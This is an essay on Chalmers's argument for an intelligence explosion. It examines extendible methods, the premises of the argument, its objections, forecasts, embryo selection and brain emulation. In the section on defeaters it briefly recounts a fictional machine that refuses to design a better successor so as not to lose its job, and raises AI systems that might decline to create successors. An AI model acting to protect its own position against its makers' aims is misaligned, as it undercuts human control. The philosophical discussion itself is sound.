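# Extendible methods for artificial intelligence and the argument for a singularity

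## The argument from human-level machines to superintelligence

A method of producing intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. The term comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it in an argument that machines as intelligent as humans would soon lead to machines more intelligent than any human, and then to superintelligence. A rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one, is called an intelligence explosion or singularity. Chalmers's argument uses extendible methods only in its middle step, from human-level intelligence to just beyond it, and what they must achieve there depends on the steps before and after.

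### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning nearly half a century before Chalmers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

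*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people build a machine, M, that is more intelligent than they are and therefore a better designer, then the best machine M can design is more intelligent than the best machine people can design. People designed M, so M is no more intelligent than the best machine they can design. M can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to M's successor and to every machine after it. However, the argument doesn't establish the size of each gain, so the gains could shrink and intelligence could level off slightly above the human level.

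Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before the proviso.)

Good's argument starts from a machine already well beyond human ability, and he said little about how to get there from a machine of human ability. In 1962 B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could achieve ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no reason for the figure. Chalmers's idea of an extendible method supplies the step from human-level machines to superintelligence that Good only guessed at.

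### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers first presented his version at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, in a talk called "Simulation and the Singularity". The magazine The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event, reported that he said the runaway process requires an extendible method. He published the full paper the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He wanted to lay out the argument in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

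He distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI, for which Chalmers writes simply "AI", is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
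2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the only dispute is whether the premises are true. Good's reasoning supports only the third. The second is a stronger claim than it first seems, because it goes from a machine as intelligent as an *average* human to one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. For it to be true, a method that produced a machine of average ability would have to improve across the whole upper range of human ability.

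### Timescales and defeaters

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. "Before too long", in the conclusion, is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, so it also means within centuries, loosely understood. He chose these spans to be cautious. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by about 2040). He was more willing to expect fast progress after human level, and thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for those later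 steps.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a shortage of resources or a nuclear war that sets technology back. Motivational defeaters are a lack of motivation or an opposing motivation. For example, people might lose interest in building AI+, governments might forbid it, or the AI+ systems themselves might prefer not to create successors. Good had already encountered this last possibility in a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. However,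 when he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since doing so would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

The qualification "absent defeaters" does not make the conclusion trivial, because Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly. If the term covered anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would only say that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. For Chalmers, a defeater blocks the use of a capacity, so the argument still has to show that the capacity exists. If human intelligence were already at the upper limit of what is possible, or if nobody could improve the method that produced the first human-level machine, the argument would be wrong even though there was no defeater. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Chalmers admits that a shortage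 of resources could be classed either way, since builders without enough energy or chips may have a capacity they cannot use, or may lack the capacity.

### Two working assumptions

The definitions of AI+ and AI++ make sense only if one can compare intelligence between very different systems. Chalmers assumes that some measure of intelligence assigns a value to every system, and he judges intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. This lets him set aside objections from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but his argument doesn't depend on refuting them, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

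The single scale is the weaker part of the assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of present systems as "jagged", since they get excellent results on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. It is hard to rank such a system above or below an average person without deciding which tasks matter most. Chalmers says that readers who reject general intelligence altogether can apply the argument to a specific ability such as programming, so long as better programmers can create still better ones and programming skill brings other important abilities with it. He treats how far the second condition holds as an open question.

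Chalmers also assumes that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. A machine that thought exactly as an average person does, but a thousand times faster, would still be human-level AI, not AI+. This assumption separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a runaway rise in processing speed as faster machines design still faster ones. It also makes the extension premise harder to satisfy, since faster hardware alone would not be enough.

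### What supports each premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Some critics, including the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require an ordinary computer, and that if brains rely on exotic quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build machines that rely on them too. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. This argument is weaker because observers exist only where evolution produced intelligence, so its success here tells us less than it seems to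 about how hard the task was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this worry in a commentary and concluded that the argument could survive it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentators, Chalmers nonetheless gave evolution a secondary role and based the premise mainly on brain emulation.

The extension premise rests on extendible methods. Chalmers observes that new technology soon makes every computing product obsolete, and he sees no reason for human-level AI to be an exception. If an extendible method produced the first human-level AI, its makers or the machine itself could soon improve the method, and the improved method would yield AI+. Most of this follows from the definition of "extendible", but the claim that human-level AI would come from such a method needs defending.

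The amplification premise needs more support than the extension premise because it requires a long run of improvements rather than a short one. Chalmers relies on Good's reasoning and on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A separate argument supports the premise's "soon after" claim. AI+ systems would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each round of design should take less time than the human effort that came before it.

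The first premise may already have come true, well ahead of Chalmers's expectations. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it has in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Chalmers's definition supplies a rough standard, an average human judged by behaviour. The claim is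 fairly strong by that standard, since the second level is already far above average. The main reason to hesitate is that the models' abilities are uneven. If the claim is right, the extension premise is now being tested.

### How a present-day model is trained and run

Chalmers listed machine learning as one possible route to human-level AI, and developers use it to build today's leading AI systems. The central component of such a system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is set through training rather than by hand. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model is typically trained to predict the next piece of a text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm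 adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have done better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The result has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers refine it in a second stage called post-training. They train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that led to outputs people preferred or a checker found correct. Good foresaw much of this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to include a very large artificial neural net and to learn partly through "positive and negative reinforcement".

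Running the finished model is called inference. A user types a question, the model uses its weights to compute an answer, and the weights ordinarily don't change. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes more computation per question and gives better results on hard problems.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a system, though people also use the word for the chips and data centres that do the work. One common unit is the single arithmetic operation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, in 2025. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how an AI company has to divide its compute among serving customers, research on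 stronger models, and research on safety.

AI models can now do part of that research, which gives Good's loop a practical form. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes the phrase "intelligence explosion" from Good, and its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers, however, think AI tools inside a human-run project resemble earlier conveniences such as modern programming languages, a view recorded in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Good's argument requires a machine that is a better designer than its makers, and a good tool can speed up their work for years without meeting that requirement.

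### The commentators of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to Chalmers's paper from philosophers, AI researchers and others, and published 26 articles. By Chalmers's count, about four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright. He did not classify the remaining article, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was about consciousness. He thought only three of the seven outright sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail.

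They also disagreed about where the argument fails. Awret (2012), who edited the collection, sorts the objections by premise in *Introduction*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield disputed the first premise, denying that the brain is a computational system that anyone could emulate. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander disputed the third, arguing that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. Drew McDermott, also an AI researcher, disputed the second. Chalmers had put forward direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as extendible methods, and McDermott argued that none of the three is extendible.

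## What makes a method extendible

Whether McDermott is right depends partly on how much the word "extendible" demands. Chalmers defines an extendible method as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". The definition appears inside his argument for the extension premise, which has four lines:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
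3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after human-level AI.

Chalmers holds that lines 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition, so only line 1 is in question. Line 2 does follow, because people will soon be able to improve a method that is easy to improve. Line 3 follows only in part. By definition, improving an extendible method yields a system more intelligent than the one before, but AI+ must be more intelligent than any human, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

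He supports line 1 by arguing that either an extendible method will produce human-level AI directly, or some other method will produce it and soon lead to an extendible one. He finds both plausible. He thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it, and he counts both as extendible. If brain emulation produces human-level AI first, it should help researchers find an extendible method, even though it isn't clearly one itself.

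The point about learning and evolution shows only that an extendible method *could* produce human-level AI, whereas line 1 is the claim that one *will*. The fallback closes this gap by changing the claim, so that the first human-level AI may come from a method that isn't extendible, so long as people have an extendible one soon afterwards. This is easier to defend than line 1, but it leaves less time, because people must both find the new method and extend it within the few decades that "soon after" allows.

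### Methods and their products

Extendibility is a property of the method for making systems, not of any one system it produces. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. That October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. The improvement came from a change in how DeepMind made such programs, not from the May program getting better at Go.

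However, the October version learned without records of human games, which earlier versions had used, so a critic could say that DeepMind had switched to a different method. Chalmers gives no rule for counting methods, though the argument can depend on how they are counted. If "computer engineering" is a single method, then nearly any AI comes from an extendible method and line 1 is trivial. If a method is one exact recipe, then every change makes a new method and nothing is extendible. Chalmers comes closest to giving a rule in his response to the commentators, where he treats ordinary extendibility as a kind of hill-climbing, or gradual improvement of a design. On that reading, an extension keeps most of the method and changes part of it.

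Direct programming, in which people write the AI's code by hand, does not fit the distinction well because the programmers improve the product itself. With machine learning and artificial evolution, Chalmers expects people to improve the algorithm and extend the process it drives.

### How easily, by whom and how far

In the argument, "easily" serves only to support "soon after", so it concerns how long an improvement takes rather than how much effort it requires. An improvement that took a thousand researchers fifteen years would therefore count as easy. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected to Chalmers that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy. He may have been right about that, but difficult improvements can still arrive within decades.

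The Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, is a slower case that fails the test. Whatever causes the rise, modern societies have a way of raising intelligent people that keeps getting better. Chalmers calculates that the trend would add 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+, but three centuries is too long to count as "soon after".

Cost is harder to classify. Suppose each improvement required ten times as many chips as the last. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, as Chalmers allows, a method could be extendible even though nobody could ever afford to extend it. If we use an argument to predict what will happen within decades, we should count foreseeable costs when judging whether a method can "easily" be improved.

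According to line 2, "we" will have the capacity to extend the method. In practice, "we" means the people who built the first human-level AI, with whatever help the machine can give them. The machine may not help much. An average person can't design AI systems, so a machine that only equals the average person would add labour but little design skill. The extension premise therefore depends mostly on the human researchers, who will by then have shown that they can build such a machine.

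McDermott argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough", because he expects AI+ systems to think of new methods themselves.

### Scalable, self-improving and general systems

A method can accept any amount of data or computation and still not be extendible, because it may stop producing better systems. Walsh points out that learning algorithms frequently "top out" on a task, after which no amount of tweaking seems to help. Extra computation might also make a system faster without making it more intelligent. But where more input does raise intelligence, supplying it extends the method, since extending a method can mean lengthening the learning process as well as improving the algorithm.

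Self-improvement is different again, because the system improves its own design. People could extend a method for decades without any help from the systems it produced. Walsh described deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in roughly these terms in 2016. Networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that hadn't improved the deep learning algorithms, which people still had to improve. AI models have since taken over part of that research. Walsh's general complaint was that the argument for a singularity involves confusing the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve at it. This is a serious objection to the amplification premise, which requires AI+ systems to design their successors, but it has little force against the extension premise, because there people can do the designing.

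A self-improving system could also start far below the human level. Chalmers notes that if such a system could produce a significantly more intelligent one, and each successor could do the same, the series would eventually pass through human-level AI and AI+ without anyone building either directly. He gives the theoretical example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was useful. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles.

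Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. AlphaGo's makers could readily improve their method, but AlphaGo could only play Go. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes humans as the textbook example of general intelligence. Yet reproduction, the method that makes humans, is not obviously extendible. The same work questions whether intelligence has a linear order. If it doesn't, there might be no answer to whether a changed method has produced a "more intelligent" system.

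### From the average human to the most intelligent

Suppose a method produces a machine exactly as intelligent as the average human, and its makers then improve the method to produce a slightly more intelligent one. The method is extendible by Chalmers's definition, but there is still no AI+. To reach AI+, the makers must find one very large improvement or keep improving the method until its products pass the most intelligent human. The definition doesn't guarantee that they can keep improving it. A method that is easy to improve once may be hard to improve again, or the gains may shrink. If the first improvement closed a third of the gap between the average and the most intelligent human, and each later one brought half as much as the one before, the machines would never close more than two thirds of the gap.

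How much the premise asks of a method therefore depends on how wide the upper half of the human range is.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is very small on the scale of possible minds. The usual reason is that all human brains are nearly identical, so getting from one end of the human range to the other should take little engineering. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this reasoning, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would make it better. People may differ in intelligence largely because they carry different harmful mutations. In that case, the similarity of their brains is very little evidence of how hard it is to build a better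 one.

The history of AI gives more direct evidence. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's level of 2800, on a scale where a beginner has about 800. AI Impacts (2020) found that draughts programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman, and Go programs took about as long. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. But image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). These are all narrow skills, and experts differ from beginners in training as well as in intelligence, so the figures are only a rough guide.

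The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives a broader estimate, placing people and AI models on a single scale using their scores on technical and scientific tests. The average human gets 0.55, a PhD-level expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so the expert is halfway between the other two. The lab estimates that the leading models passed the average human in December 2022 and the expert in May 2025. On a straight-line projection, they would pass the top performers around October 2027, a little under five years after passing the average human.

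The estimate is shaky because most of the human groups have only two to four scores each, and the lab left out tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the lab put those tests back, average humans ranked above the experts. Its data also stop at GPT-5. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) pointed out in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that AI models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. The projected date therefore looks too late, at least for mathematics.

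Five years fits easily within "decades", and forty years just about does, so on this evidence the gap between the average and the best human doesn't refute the extension premise. But the extension may have to be quite large, so "small finite extendibility" is a misleading description of what the premise needs.

The gap would close if "human-level AI" meant a machine as intelligent as the most intelligent human. Any improvement would then yield AI+, and line 3 would follow from the definition, as Chalmers says. But the equivalence premise would have to hold for a machine of that level. His main argument for it, from brain emulation, would still work fairly well, since people who could emulate an average brain could presumably emulate an exceptional one. Developers who use machine learning can't just copy a better brain, so they would have to make the same progress, but before their machine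 counted as human-level instead of afterwards.

### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at the activities of teaching. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers. This would lead to a "teaching explosion" that would leave current education far behind.

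The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. The form alone therefore can't establish Good's conclusion, and anyone who accepts that conclusion has to say how designing machines differs from teaching people. Chalmers sees two likely faults in the teaching version. First, people can train ordinary teachers, but it isn't obvious that any simple extension of the training methods would produce a superteacher. Second, a teacher who is ten per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are ten per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

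The doubt about ever producing a superteacher is a doubt about extendibility. Teacher training seems to meet the literal definition (with "better teachers" in place of "more intelligent systems"), because colleges can improve their courses and turn out better teachers. But better courses might raise the average a good deal without producing anyone better than today's best teachers. A plausible reason is that training can't redesign brains. It can supply missing knowledge or practice, but it does much less to overcome limits of memory and attention. AI designers can, at least in principle, change whatever limits their systems, whether that is the memory, the learning rule or the number of parts. Chalmers says only that a defender of Good could claim a difference in these respects. If this is the relevant difference, a method is extendible to the extent that its users control what limits its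 products.

### Human intelligence as a limit

Chalmers lists three ways to resist line 1. Human beings might be as intelligent as any system could be. They might be at a local peak, with no easy path from systems like them to more intelligent ones. Or more intelligent systems might be possible, but humans might be able to create intelligence only up to exactly the human level. He finds none of these very plausible in advance, but thinks they should at least be mentioned.

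His argument against an absolute limit is that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the top of it. *How Smart Are Humans?* similarly argues that because humans are much more intelligent than animals, the range of possible intelligence must be very wide, and it would be surprising to find humans at the top. The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, since it shows how much room there is below humans, not how much there is above.

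Most sceptics accept that intelligence could rise somewhat above the human level. Walsh wrote that any limits to intelligence need not lie far beyond our own, but he also expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) doubts that intelligence can improve exponentially beyond the human level, or at least by more than "a small number of degrees". A small number of degrees would be enough for AI+. These doubts challenge the amplification premise, not the extension premise.

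The limit objection also doesn't quite apply to line 1, where Chalmers directs it. Suppose the most intelligent human is at the limit of intelligence. A method that produces machines of average human intelligence could still be extendible, because people could improve it until its machines reached that limit. Line 1 would then be true but AI+ would be impossible, so the false line would be line 3, which was supposed to be true by definition.

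A narrower version of the claim is that people are near the limit at particular tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is unusual, and that in many other areas unavoidable randomness limits performance and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

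Forecasting tournaments now test that prediction. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI bots by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, well within chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Earlier that summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records. We would expect parity if humans are at the limit, but also, for a while, if machines are in the process of overtaking them. If the bots do stall here, that would be poor evidence that nothing can be more intelligent than a human, because the unpredictability of elections would explain the stall.

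### Local peaks and hill-leaping

If we picture the possible designs for a mind as a landscape in which height stands for intelligence, a local peak is a point from which every small step leads down. A hill-climber takes small steps and keeps only those that lead upwards, so it would stop there even if much higher ground lay elsewhere. If human-level machines were at such a peak, small changes to the method would not produce more intelligent machines, and the method wouldn't be extendible.

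Chalmers replies that intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions and possible paths, which makes a hill-climbing method less likely to get stuck at a local maximum. How much this helps depends on whether designers can vary the parts of a mind independently. If the parts depend closely on each other, changing one makes the others work worse, and moving along most of those dimensions lowers intelligence.

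His other, better reply is that designers can spot a favourable region some distance away and go straight to it instead of taking small steps, which he calls "hill-leaping". He grants that some regions may be out of reach of both climbing and leaping, but thinks the two together can take designers far beyond ordinary human capacities.

But a leap replaces the old method with a new one, so it doesn't make the old method extendible. It supports line 1 only through the fallback claim that a dead-end method soon leads to an extendible one. Researchers may also be slow to leap. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI field tends to herd around popular ideas and that it sidelined neural networks for many decades.

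Another weakness of the objection is that it concerns systems *like us*. A machine that matches human intelligence with a different design is at the same height but elsewhere in the landscape, so the ground around it may slope upwards even if human brains are on a peak. The objection works best against brain emulation, which starts exactly where humans are.

### Whether builders can exceed their own level

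That leaves the possibility that higher intelligence exists but people can't build it. Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answers that artificial evolution and machine learning may work quite differently from human intelligence, so designers needn't understand their own minds first. AlphaGo supports him, though only for one game, because its engineers built a better Go player than themselves or any other human.

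The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued more formally that ordinary computing machines can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. If human minds are ordinary computing machines, mice, apes and Einstein all fall within the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it.

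Walsh complains that advocates of the singularity assume humans are intelligent enough to start it. This is a fair complaint, but he also argues that human intelligence is nothing special, just one region of a spectrum that runs up from cockroaches through mice. If he is right, it would be quite a coincidence for the human ability to build minds to stop at exactly the human level, and anyone who thinks it does should be able to explain why. One possible reason is that the method works by copying humans, since even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original.

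## Human reproduction and brain emulation as test cases

People can already reliably make human-level intelligence by having children. Chalmers uses this as his first example of a method that isn't obviously extendible. His second is brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's workings. In his 2009 talk, according to The New Atlantis, he said that neither method was extendible, but his 2010 paper is more guarded.

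Human reproduction is not currently an extendible method because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't turn babies into geniuses. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, and couples who conceive more easily or have healthier pregnancies will have more or healthier children from much the same range of ability. Good care in pregnancy can prevent damage to a child's brain, but it doesn't improve the brain's design. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, but he doesn't develop the idea. Geneticists have since produced evidence on how much a simpler technique, embryo selection, could achieve.

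### Selecting embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a clinic might implant one of them. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* recounts that clinics first tested embryos for single-gene diseases, and later for abnormal numbers of chromosomes and for sex. To select for intelligence, a clinic would instead calculate a polygenic score for each embryo and implant the one with the highest. The score adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people.

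Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known early estimates. They assumed that the relevant genetic differences between embryos of the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. With a perfect genetic predictor, the best of ten embryos would then be about 11.5 points above a random one on average. They concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that stem cell technology could make the changes very large.

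The stem cell proposal is to repeat embryo selection in the laboratory. Technicians would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Because no embryo would have to grow into an adult between rounds, many generations of selection would fit into a fraction of the time it takes to raise one child. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits the idea to Shulman in 2009 and suggests that it could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations (for IQ, one standard deviation is 15 points). The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

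### How well genes predict intelligence within a family

A polygenic score can predict differences between strangers partly because genes are correlated with family circumstances. Children with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who may also have more education and money. That part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. The score's usefulness for that choice depends on how well it predicts differences between siblings, whose genes differ through what King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls the "Mendelian lottery".

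Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured this in British fraternal twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the link between polygenic score and general cognitive ability in adulthood was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 between twins. For height, the link fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53. Socioeconomic differences between families accounted for most of the gap in the cognitive and educational results.

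Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different design in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, which compared 4,968 children with both of their parents. A child's own genetic score still predicted IQ after the researchers allowed for the parents' scores, so the inherited variants themselves are probably responsible. But it predicted IQ less strongly than the ordinary comparison between families had suggested. They also found that rare gene-damaging variants lower IQ, which fits the idea that people differ because they carry different harmful mutations. But they cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in adult cognitive performance, so removing them from an embryo would usually make little difference.

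These results shrink the 2014 estimate considerably. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the gain depends only on how much one couple's embryos differ genetically and how accurately the score predicts within families. Siblings' scores vary about 70 per cent as much as those of unrelated people, and the best of ten embryos should score about one and a half standard deviations above the siblings' average. If the correlation between score and IQ is 0.15, the gain is roughly two and a half IQ points. A predictor three times as strong would give about seven. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used 2016–17 data to put the upper bound for common variants at nine points.

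### An extended method or a different one

Embryo selection yields children who are slightly more intelligent on average. It adds one step to reproduction and keeps nearly everything else (fertilisation, pregnancy, upbringing), so by the hill-climbing standard it is an extension of the old method. Reproduction with IVF and gene sequencing is therefore literally extendible, though not very far. If going from an average person to beyond the most intelligent takes about 90 points, as in Chalmers's calculation about the Flynn effect, a couple's descendants would need about eight rounds of selection even with a perfect predictor. That would take two centuries at 25 years a generation.

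Repeated selection in the laboratory might take only decades, but it is harder to describe as an improvement to human reproduction. Technicians would breed a population of embryos towards a target, without waiting for children to grow up and have children of their own. This looks more like artificial evolution, which Chalmers already counts as an extendible method, carried out in cells instead of software. I think it is better described as a replacement for reproduction, though his definition doesn't settle this.

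It is also uncertain whether the gains would keep adding up. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that prediction stayed linear up to the extremes, with people three standard deviations above the average score doing one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, but family circumstances inflate the result because it compares people across the population. The comparison also covers only naturally occurring combinations of genes. After many rounds of selection, the embryos would be unlike anyone in the data behind the scores, and there would be less variation left to select from.

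Even a complete success might not produce AI+. Chalmers sets the human baseline at present standards, so enhanced people can exceed it, but he says it isn't obvious that a wholly biological system should count as artificial.

### Why a better emulation is only a better copy

A brain emulation is better the more closely it matches the original brain. A crude emulation might hardly think at all, and its makers could raise its intelligence by correcting errors, so at first the method looks perfectly extendible. Once the remaining errors no longer affect its thinking, correcting them does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers accordingly says only that better emulation stops producing more intelligent systems "beyond a certain point".

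If the makers copied the most intelligent human instead of an average one, emulation could get right up to the threshold of AI+ without crossing it, and a very small gain from some other source would then be enough. (Present mapping methods require a dead brain cut into very thin slices, which narrows the choice of donors.)

### The state of brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

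Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. They have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and have mapped a female fruit fly's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. For mammals they have only fragments. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

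In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons and about fifty million synapses to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing the strength of its connections. That is a serious omission if the aim is intelligence. Teams have also run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified biology, and nobody has a human connectome to base one on.

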